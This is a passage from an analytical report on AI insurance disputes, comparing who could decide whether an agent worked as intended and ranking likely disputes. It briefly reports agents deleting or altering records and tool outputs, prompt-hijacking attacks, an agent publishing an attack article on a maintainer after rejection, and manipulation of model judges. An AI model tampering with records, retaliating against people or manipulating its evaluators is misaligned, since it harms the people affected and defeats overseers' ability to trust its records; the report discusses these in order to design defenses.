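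Hardly anyone outside the insurer learns of these decisions. Insurers keep claim files confidential, legal privilege usually protects their lawyers' advice, and settlement agreements often forbid the parties to discuss the terms. Published cases are therefore an unusual sample, because somebody had enough money at stake to keep fighting and both sides thought they could win. A vendor buying cover should ask its broker for anonymized examples of AI claims the insurer has paid and refused, because they may show more about how the insurer reads its policy than court reports do.

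### The possible deciders

The table compares seven deciders that a contract or policy could rely on. The times and costs are rough estimates and assume a dispute about as large as the refund claim.

| Decider | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Cost | Consistency | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's adjuster | Works for one side | Claims, seldom AI | Weeks or months | Low for the policyholder | Varies between adjusters | The policyholder can sue |
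| Judge or jury | High | Law; witnesses explain the technology | Often years | Highest | Published rulings guide later cases | Broad on law, narrow on a jury's findings |
| Arbitrator | High if both sides choose | The parties can select for it | Months | High | Awards are usually private | Very narrow |
| Appointed expert | High if the expert has no ties to either side | Best on a technical question | Weeks | Moderate | Depends on the instructions | Very narrow |
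| Standing committee | Members may have money at stake | High | Days or weeks | Shared by the market | One answer for every contract | Depends on its rules |
| Certifying auditor | The vendor usually pays | Testing, not contract meaning | Finishes before the loss | Part of the certificate | High if the tests stay the same | Depends on the certifier |
| Automated checker | Depends on who wrote the rule and keeps the records | Only what the rule contains | Seconds | Cents | Same records, same answer | None unless the contract adds one |

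A certifying auditor, such as one who assesses agents for AIUC-1, can provide evidence of how the agent performed before a loss but has no reason to decide who pays for the loss. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties choose and pay. An American court can set aside an arbitrator's award for reasons such as fraud or bias, but not because the arbitrator misread the contract. Some states restrict arbitration clauses in insurance policies, so a vendor should check state law before relying on one.

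Expert determination is narrower than arbitration. The parties agree that a specialist will answer a defined question and that they will accept the answer. English courts generally enforce that answer even if it is wrong, as long as the expert answered the question set by the contract. This works well for a question like "how many refunds were owed?" It is less suitable for "did the agent work as intended?" because the expert would have to choose a meaning for "intended", and a court could do little if the expert chose badly.

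American property insurance policies have long divided disputes between experts and courts. Under a typical appraisal clause, the insurer and the policyholder each choose an appraiser, the appraisers choose an umpire, and any two of the three can set the amount of the loss. A court decides whether the policy covers it. But courts disagree about whether appraisers may decide how much of a roof's damage came from hail and how much from age.

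### The panel for artificial general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI specified who would decide whether a term much vaguer than "resolved" applied. Their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, gave Microsoft rights that depended on whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

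*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to check than the 2019 definition, but it measures something different, since a company could earn $100 billion from a system that outperforms people at only a few kinds of work.

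Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 and now included models built after AGI.

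The two companies had therefore handed the question to outsiders and reduced what depended on the answer. They had also divided the roles sensibly, since OpenAI, which stood to gain from a declaration, could make one, but the panel could refuse to confirm it. But they hadn't disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two chief executives showed no shared definition of AGI in a joint podcast. If the unpublished contract was no clearer, the panel would have had to write the definition as well as apply it.

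In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On April 27, they announced an amendment under which OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's license through 2032 would no longer be exclusive (OpenAI, 2026).

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* says only that the new wording appears to refer to the clause. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel, or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still have a say over those rights. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the loss of exclusivity as a new revision, although the April amendment had already ended exclusivity.

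Six months after creating the panel, the companies replaced its most valuable decision with a date and a cap. The vendor and the retailer could do something similar with the daily refund limit, which stops the payments without anyone having to decide what "resolved" means. If they leave any terms to judgment, they should agree on the definitions before appointing someone to apply them.

### The committees that decide when a borrower has defaulted

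A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. The seller pays the buyer if a named borrower has a "credit event", such as a missed payment. It can be hard to tell whether a credit event has happened, for instance when a government intervenes in a failing bank, and a huge number of swaps can depend on the answer.

Since 2009, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided such questions for the whole market under rules from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body. In *Strengthening DC Governance*, ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), writes that these swaps could not be cleared without a single determination. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers, so it could lose heavily if one decider made it pay a buyer while another excused the matching seller.

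When ISDA (2016) described the committees, each had 15 voting firms. Ten were from the "sell side", mostly the banks that deal in swaps, and five were from the "buy side", such as investment funds. Three more firms had a consultative role, and clearing houses observed. Anyone trading the swaps could supply information. The committee then applied the standard contract to the facts.

A decision on whether a credit event has occurred needs an 80% supermajority. If all 15 firms vote, 12 must agree, so four can block a decision. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes a committee that could not reach 80% on whether government intervention in the Portuguese bank Novo Banco was a credit event, so the question had to go to independent, senior market figures. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists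 the questions eligible for external review, including whether a credit event has occurred and which debts traders can use to settle their swaps.

The voting rule partly offsets the committees' main weakness. Their members work at many of the largest firms trading the swaps, according to the financial news service IFR. Firms with a stake in the outcome can decide a question when nearly all of them agree, but they lose control of it when they are seriously divided. The rule gives no protection if most of the members stand to gain from the same wrong answer.

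After years of criticism, ISDA commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the committees' structure but asked it not to examine the substance of any decision (Linklaters, 2024). The firm's proposals, listed in ISDA's *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024), included adding independent members, creating a separate governance body, and letting a simple majority refer complex questions to an independent panel. Market participants broadly supported many of the proposals, including up to three independent members, but a significant minority objected to some (ISDA, 2024).

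Adding three independent members would not change much by itself. If the threshold stayed at 80%, a decision would need 15 of 18 votes, so the 15 trading firms could still decide without the independents if they all agreed. Allowing referral by simple majority would matter more, because a committee could send out a hard question without first failing to agree on it. In July 2025, the committees voted to amend their rules to set up a governance committee, which considers market feedback and adopts rule changes (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). An interviewee had told IFR that the arrangement "looks pretty funny" to an outsider and that perceptions matter.

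A committee like this might suit AI insurance if one model update caused losses at thousands of businesses whose policies had the same wording. The committee could decide once, for every policyholder, whether the update was a failure. It would be a poor choice for the refund agent, whose purpose depends on one sales contract and one manager's instruction.

### Insurance that checks the record itself

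In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose letting software decide some insurance claims. In their system, the *agent* does the work, the *provider* builds and operates the agent, the *user* gives it tasks and files any claim, and the *verifier* checks the claim.

The provider turns some of its ordinary-language policies into coded promises, such as that an email assistant will write only to people on a list. For each promise, it deposits money with a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that releases funds under fixed rules. The verifier later calculates φ(T; θ), where φ is the rule, T is the execution trace, and θ holds the settings (here, the list of permitted recipients). The result is either "violated" or "satisfied". The user receives a fixed payment if it is "violated" and loses the deposit made when filing the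 claim if it is "satisfied".

Only objective violations count, meaning those a formal rule can establish from the trace. Hua and colleagues contrast "never send money to account 183509" with "never send money to people I don't like". Somebody has to interpret the second policy, so the system can't enforce it.

The design assumes that the agent may break its promises and delete any records it can reach, and that the provider may alter or withhold a trace after the event. To catch this, the software signs a digital fingerprint of the record after each action and sends it to the user. In one trial, the researchers had the provider delete a forbidden action before submitting the trace. The claim succeeded only when the user had a signed fingerprint. A provider that doesn't produce matching records within three days loses automatically.

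Users may cheat too, for example by tricking the agent into a violation. They still get paid, because the agent is supposed to keep its promises whatever anyone tells it. The system depends on the provider installing the recorder correctly, the agent being unable to tamper with it or forge a user's approval, and the verifier being honest. A provider that knows how to trigger a violation could also claim its own reserve before real victims do, though everyone could see that the money was gone.

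Hua and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of simulated tasks. They changed two of the setups to record more information, such as a customer's approval of the exact action.

| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught from ordinary records | Caught from fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, where attackers try to hijack the agent | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not changed |
| τ³-bench, airline and retail customer service | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
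| ClawsBench, office work | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, where a typical violation is sending money or data to an address that isn't on a list. Customer service is much closer to the refund agent's work, and there the checker missed two-fifths of the runs with violations even with fuller records. To catch 81 of the runs it missed, it would have had to work out whether something the agent told a customer came from the customer, the tools, or neither. Among runs with no violation, it raised false alarms in 6.7% with ordinary records and 7.4% with fuller ones.

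Some of the false alarms were disputes about purpose. One ClawsBench policy requires an agent to change strategy after more than three identical requests. The rule is meant to prevent loops. In one run, the agent reread a document several times while making a single edit, and the coded promise counted the requests and reported a violation. A panel of three language models found no violation, but two human reviewers agreed with the coded promise.

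The verifier took only about 0.3 seconds to check a trace of 10,000 records, and filing a claim and getting a verdict cost less than one cent in fees. But if the refund vendor had promised only that no payment would exceed $200, all 3,000 payments would pass the check, and the retailer would lose its claim and its deposit.

The companies can turn part of the purpose into a rule. A promise could require a record that the parcel never arrived before the agent refunds its price, or cap the day's total refunds. Such a rule would have caught most of the 3,000 payments. It still wouldn't settle whether a goodwill payment was proper or whether the agent should have believed a customer who said the parcel arrived empty. The payout is also fixed in advance and limited to one per promise in each session, so it may bear little relation to the $300,000 loss. Hua and colleagues give a clearer example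 of what the system can't decide, in which an agent published an article attacking a project's maintainer after its code contribution was rejected. The trace could prove that the agent published the article, but not that it was defamatory.

### Language models as judges

A language model could read the complaints that a coded rule can't handle, but its answer may change with the wording of the question, as it did in the insurance disputes that Purushothama and colleagues tested. The parties can reduce that problem by agreeing on the model's version and the exact question before any loss occurs.

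The parties can't easily prevent a panel of models from missing the same thing. Hua and colleagues used Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to label their test runs and took the majority's answer. The panel matched the human reviewers on 27 of 30 customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs. But the reviewers had found violations in five of the office runs, and the panel found only one of the five. Cohen's kappa for the office runs was 0.14. Five violations is a small sample, and the two human reviewers had disagreed on three of the 30 runs before discussing them. Still, a judge that overlooked four failures out of five would favor an insurer over a policyholder.

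The judge could also be manipulated, because it reads text that an interested party or the agent itself may have written. Hua and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A contract can limit this risk by requiring that the judge see only records the agent couldn't edit. False records can mislead people too, but a lawyer can question a human expert about how they reached a conclusion. Questioning a model doesn't offer the same check, because its account of its own verdict is as unreliable as the PocketOS agent's confession.

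Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, avoid the problem by using documented rules instead of model judges to estimate the likely cost of an agent's actions for insurance. Anyone can inspect the rules. One, for example, counts an action as riskier if nobody can undo it. On 5,000 coding traces, their score ranked risk slightly less well than a neural network did (0.637 against 0.676, where 0.5 is chance). They accepted the difference because the network would be hard to justify to customers or claims adjusters. Experts who checked 300 of the paper's labels left 295 unchanged, although they may have been more likely to agree with a label they were shown than to choose the same one themselves. The labels are also meant for pricing insurance, and a rule that works on average can still be wrong about the claim in dispute.

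The best reply to these objections is that having people judge every refund would cost too much. Three models could read all 3,000 refunds in an afternoon. As in the test of the contract's wording, people could then read the cases where the models disagree and a sample of the rest. The models' answers would determine which cases people read first, and a person would still make any decision that either company challenges.

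### A procedure for the refund agent

For the refund agent, the facts should go to an expert and the meaning of the words to an arbitrator or a court. The sales contract could provide this:

1. Within ten business days of a written claim, the companies appoint an expert who has no business with either of them, their insurers or the model developer. If they can't agree, a professional body named in the contract chooses.
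2. The expert reports what the agent did, which version was running, which customers were owed money, when each company noticed the problem, and what the refunds cost.
3. If an answer depends on a disputed word, the expert gives the result under each side's reading and does not choose between them.
4. An arbitrator chooses the reading and decides whether the vendor used reasonable care.
5. For claims under $50,000, the expert decides everything.

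Step 3 keeps the expert from accidentally deciding what the contract means. The expert would report no loss if "resolved" means closed, $300,000 if the agent could refund only customers who were owed money, and $270,000 if the contract also allowed goodwill payments and staff would have made 300 of them. The arbitrator can then concentrate on interpreting the wording, knowing the loss under each reading. Step 5 gives up some protection against a bad reading, but a $30,000 claim is too small to justify two proceedings.

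The vendor also needs its insurer to accept the result. Otherwise the arbitrator could hold the vendor liable because the agent failed to settle complaints on their merits, while the adjuster could refuse to pay because the agent did as the manager instructed, leaving the vendor to pay the $270,000 itself. An endorsement to the policy could bind the insurer to the expert's findings of fact and the arbitrator's reading of "resolves" and, in return, let the insurer take part in both proceedings. The insurer will probably insist on keeping the right to argue that its own exclusions apply.

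Those arguments are better suited to a court, at least when the exclusion is standard wording that the insurer uses in thousands of policies. A lawsuit is slower, but either side can appeal if the judge misreads the exclusion, and the next adjuster to apply it will have a published ruling to follow.

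## Judge where disputes are most likely

By December 2026, courts had published few rulings on insurance for AI losses. As far as public reports show, no court had applied an exclusion written specifically for AI. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), a law firm's advice to corporate policyholders, calls these exclusions "new and untested". Any ranking of future disputes is therefore a forecast that must rely mostly on contract wording and related cases.

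### The lawsuits so far

The nearest coverage cases concern the design of social media and games. Meta lost its claim for defense costs because the judge treated its design choices as deliberate. Google is in a similar dispute with the insurer AIG over coverage for thousands of lawsuits about harm to minors. Santiago (2026) reports in *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California* that Google sued in California 16 days before AIG sued in Delaware, and that the Delaware court put AIG's case on hold. In January, another insurer asked a federal court in Arkansas to rule that it need not defend a company accused of causing a child's gaming addiction, according to *Insurer Disputes Coverage For Suit Seeking Damages For Minor's Video Game Addiction* (Mealey's, 2026).

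Some cases with "AI" and "insurer" in the headline are not about whether a policy covers a loss that AI caused. *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026) begins with a March order that made UnitedHealth produce documents about its own practices. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave someone who had settled a case against Nippon.

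Warranty cases have not settled much more. The Amenity ruling left open what the software was for, and the Catholic health system's complaint was still unproven when Ferrarin reported it in April.

This shortage of rulings is weak evidence that disputes will be rare. The standard AI exclusions date from January 2026, and insurers usually add them to a policy only when it renews. A policyholder then has to suffer a loss, make a claim, be refused and decide to sue, and many policyholders will settle before a judge rules.

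### Six situations, ranked

The table estimates how likely a loss is to lead to a dispute about what the AI system was intended to do. Wording, parties and money each get a score from 1 to 3. A 3 for wording means reasonable readers would probably disagree about a typical loss. The score for parties is the number of parties that could plausibly claim to have set the system's purpose, up to three. A 3 for money means the answer could decide who bears a very large loss, or the same loss at many businesses. The total is the product of the scores, because people rarely fight over a vague term when no money depends on it.

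| Situation | Wording | Parties | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with broad goals and real permissions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Losses on the border between cyber, technology and general liability policies | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| A chain of developer, integrator and deployer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Model updates during a contract | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| General-purpose models with no single stated purpose | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
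| Sales claims that outrun the documentation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The scores are judgments, and someone else could reasonably change several of them by a point. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them gives the same top two and the same last place.

**Agents with broad goals** are the most likely to cause disputes because the refund agent's problem could easily recur. Any manager can type "reduce open complaints", and an agent that is allowed to make payments can lose money within hours if it misreads that goal. The manager, the vendor and the developer can then each give a different account of what the agent was meant to do. Agents with narrow tasks, such as looking up a parcel, should cause far fewer disputes even if they make more mistakes.

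**Border losses** rank second because one event can fit several policies. Suppose the agent, while settling a complaint, emails one customer's address to another, who goes there and assaults the first customer. A lawsuit could describe this as a privacy breach, a software defect or a bodily injury, and a different insurer may handle each kind of claim. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this "classification risk", because cover may depend more on how the claimant's lawyer pleads the case than on the technology. It also warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy independently, so a loss may not be covered by any of them. Kenneally's *Artificial Insurance* compares conventional insurance with 15 categories of AI risk and also finds significant gaps.

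Intention matters at the boundaries between these policies because coverage under each depends on a different question about it. The cyber insurer may ask whether the retailer authorized the agent to send the address, while the technology insurer asks whether sending it was a failure of the product. If both insurers read the agent's permissions as broadly as possible, the retailer and vendor may collect from neither.

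**A chain of companies** produces disputes even when each contract is clear. An integrator is a company that builds a product around another company's model, as the refund vendor did. It can promise the retailer correct refunds while its supplier promises only a model that follows instructions. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists chains in which the companies have different insurers among the issues courts have yet to resolve. The money score is only 2 because liability caps often limit what each company can recover from the next.

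**Model updates** could cause many small claims at once. If an update costs 2,000 businesses $20,000 each, the total loss is $40 million, but few of them could afford to sue alone. An insurer with the same wording in all 2,000 policies would have good reason to contest the first claim. In a similar manufacturing example from Lyons, a badly calibrated vision system passes a whole production run of defective goods before anybody notices. A contract that names the model version and requires a retest should prevent many of these disputes, so the wording scores only 2.

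**General-purpose models** have the vaguest purpose, but their makers seldom promise customers a particular result. In the Nippon case, for example, OpenAI argues that Nippon's complaint belongs against the person who went to court, and not "the tool she used", according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026). If the judge accepts that, or OpenAI's separate argument from litigation privilege, nobody will have to decide what ChatGPT was for. But once a seller offers the same model for a specific job, the buyer has a promise to enforce.

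**Sales claims** may well produce the most lawsuits of the six, but fewer of them will depend on intended behavior. A regulator or shareholder can win by showing that a statement was false when the company made it, as regulators did with performance claims. In a dispute between businesses, the signed contract often displaces the sales material, so most of the remaining conflicts are between the contract's own terms.

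### Exclusions that don't mention purpose

An insurance exclusion can end several of these disputes early by making the AI agent's purpose irrelevant. Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, offers insurers three exclusions for generative AI. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code.

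The definition depends on what a system *can* do. A language model that a retailer uses only to sort complaints into two folders would count, because it can write text. The word "responses" is less clear. Big "I" contrasts generative AI with systems that process data and make decisions, but a fraud detector that outputs "suspicious" or "not suspicious" arguably gives a response too. An insurer that relies on this reading could lose, because courts read exclusions narrowly.

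Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for separate policies covering products and completed work.

None of these forms affects the 3,000 refunds, which caused no injury or property damage. Suppose instead that a customer reports a smoking heater, the retailer's agent replies that it is safe to use, and the heater burns down the customer's kitchen. Under an ordinary general liability policy, the retailer and its insurer might argue over whether the fire was an accident and whether the retailer should have expected it. Under CG 40 47, they would argue over whether the fire arose out of the agent's reply, and it would make no difference if the retailer proved that it had built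 the agent to pass every safety question to a person.

The phrase "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect. Shumaker explains that the AI does not have to be the only cause of the harm, and that the dispute may be over whether its connection to the harm is close enough. But Policyholder Pulse, a pro-policyholder blog, says courts have refused to treat such phrases as an automatic bar to coverage. They have found coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, or where a lawsuit mixes excluded claims with others.

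Both positions are plausible, and the outcome would probably depend on the sequence of events. If the customer had unplugged the heater and switched it back on because of the agent's reply, the insurer has a strong case. If the heater was already burning when the customer wrote, the retailer can argue that the fire arose out of faulty wiring. In either case, the insurer may have to defend the retailer in court, because the customer will probably allege faulty wiring as well as bad advice, and one potentially covered allegation can be enough to trigger that duty.

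The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further with what brokers call an absolute exclusion. According to Big "I", it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, including people outside the policyholder's business. Read literally, it could exclude a claim because a supplier used AI to draft a faulty instruction, or because a claimant wrongly alleged that somebody did. Fenwick reports that similar exclusions are appearing in policies for directors and officers, employment practices and fiduciary liability.

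| Exclusion | What the insurer must show | The 3,000 refunds | The heater fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury or damage arising out of generative AI | No effect, because general liability cover would not apply anyway | May remove the retailer's cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI | No effect | No effect |
| CG 35 08 | Injury or damage arising out of generative AI, under a products policy | No effect | May remove the cover |
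| An absolute exclusion in an errors and omissions policy | A connection to anyone's actual or alleged use of AI | Probably removes the vendor's cover | Little effect, because these policies often exclude injury and property damage |

For the refund vendor, an absolute exclusion would be far more damaging than all three Verisk forms. A company that sells only AI agents would have almost no cover left under its errors and omissions policy. It could argue that a court should not read an exclusion so broadly that the cover becomes illusory. That argument is weaker for a company that also sells ordinary software, because its policy would still cover that software.

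### How much cover is still silent

Policies that don't mention AI can still lead to arguments about purpose, because the insurer has to rely on older terms such as "accident" or "failure to perform". Their unstated cover for AI losses shrinks only as insurers add exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. It also says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

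Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how often insurers do so. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that in July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article suggested that some insurers would hesitate because an aggressive exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August. In September, Rosanes reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) that the form was on thousands of general liability policies. Adoption has started quickly, but these policies are probably still a small part of the American market.

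Other insurers are writing explicit AI cover into policies that previously didn't mention AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding this cover to their main business policies, while American insurers are focusing on exclusions. Explicit cover may lead to more disputes about purpose, since deciding whether an AI system has failed requires some account of what it was supposed to do.

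### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the CER framework, is the most detailed study of this market. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to find sources and check consistency. They recorded whether insurers' public materials described the threat as covered, described it as excluded, left its treatment uncertain, or showed no position on it.

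| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or gray | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No visible position | 969 | 67.8% | |

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers. The last column of the table is a forecast of what people will dispute and is not part of their study.

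| Tier | Examples | Likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | Invented answers, model drift, bias, copyright infringement | Whether the system failed, and by whose standard |
| Silent | Attacks that run up a customer's computing bill | Whether an older policy's words fit the loss |
| Actively excluded | Many of the same threats, under policies such as Berkley's | Whether AI was involved |
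| Outside ordinary private insurance | Unsafe agent designs, knowing lies about AI, one model's failure harming thousands of businesses | Who should have prevented the loss, and who can afford it |

The same threat can appear in more than one tier because one insurer may cover invented answers while another excludes them. The paper's most useful finding for a buyer is therefore that the choice of policy matters as much as the kind of loss. Insurers also describe their products so differently that Leung and colleagues coded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy as covering 44 of the 55 threats, but Munich Re's aiSure as covering only 12. aiSure is narrower because it centers on a performance guarantee, which should also make its trigger easier to check.

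The study codes insurers' public statements, not their signed policies. If a product page named "hallucination", the coders marked hallucination as covered, even though the policy might define the word narrowly or attach conditions. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that coding the policy wording would produce substantially fewer findings of coverage. Their coding may also understate exclusions. They coded Verisk's exclusions as removing only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's, but warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would make Verisk's exclusions reach much further.

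The agreement between coders would help a reader judge these figures, but the paper reports those statistics only in its supplementary material. Raw agreement would overstate the coders' reliability, because most combinations have no visible position. If three coders assigned the four codes at random, in the proportions of the final table, any two of them would agree about 50% of the time. Raw agreement of 80% would then mean a kappa of only about 0.6.

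The combinations on which the coders first disagreed may be the best guide to future disputes, because people with the same materials and rules drew different conclusions about them, as adjusters might. The published table doesn't show these disagreements. The coders resolved what they could through discussion and gave a more conservative code to anything still contested.

The group's companion study, which the paper summarizes, matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven affirmative codes and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes. Drift may still cause losses that go unrecorded, because a slow fall in accuracy rarely makes the news. But the mismatch suggests that the amount of cover on sale poorly predicts where claims will come from.

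### The case for causation, disclaimers and caps

Many lawyers would expect few of these disputes to depend on intention. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or securities, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's (2026) version of Jergler's article. The new exclusions make causation the main question. In disputes between businesses, disclaimers and liability caps can settle a claim before anyone considers what the system was intended to do.

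A cap can even make a lawsuit over the system's purpose cost more than it is likely to recover. Suppose the vendor's contract limits its liability to the past year's fees, which were $60,000. If the retailer has a 70% chance of proving that the refunds were a failure, its claim has an expected value of $42,000, which is less than the $50,000 a lawsuit would cost. The vendor's liability insurer benefits too, since it normally owes no more than the vendor does. CSIS argues that, across the market, vendors' caps push losses down to the businesses that deploy AI.

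This view is probably right about general liability policies and contracts with low caps. It is less convincing for errors and omissions policies and performance warranties, which pay only after someone shows a failure. Even a dispute about causation may depend on what the system was meant to do, because a loss is the difference between what happened and what should have happened. For example, an accountant can't calculate the refund loss without knowing whether the agent was supposed to make goodwill payments.

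A reasonable forecast is that about four of the first 20 published American rulings on insurance coverage for losses caused by generative AI will depend mainly on what the system was meant to do. Eight or more would suggest that the skeptics are wrong, and one or none would support them. Rulings should be counted by the judge's reasons, because lawyers may present an argument about purpose as one about causation or damages.

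Insurers' refusal letters would be better evidence than published rulings. A large broker could take 200 refused AI claims, remove the names, and record the main reason for each refusal. If insurers mostly cited an AI exclusion, a cap or a missing causal link, purpose matters less than the ranking suggests. If they often wrote that the system "performed as designed", disputes about intended behavior are already happening outside court.

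The balance could also shift before there are enough rulings to count. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through errors and omissions policies as well as general liability. If absolute exclusions become standard in errors and omissions policies, a vendor like the one in the refund case will have little reason to argue with its insurer about purpose, because it will have no cover whether or not the agent worked. The retailer will still have to argue about purpose with the vendor, which would have to pay any damages itself.
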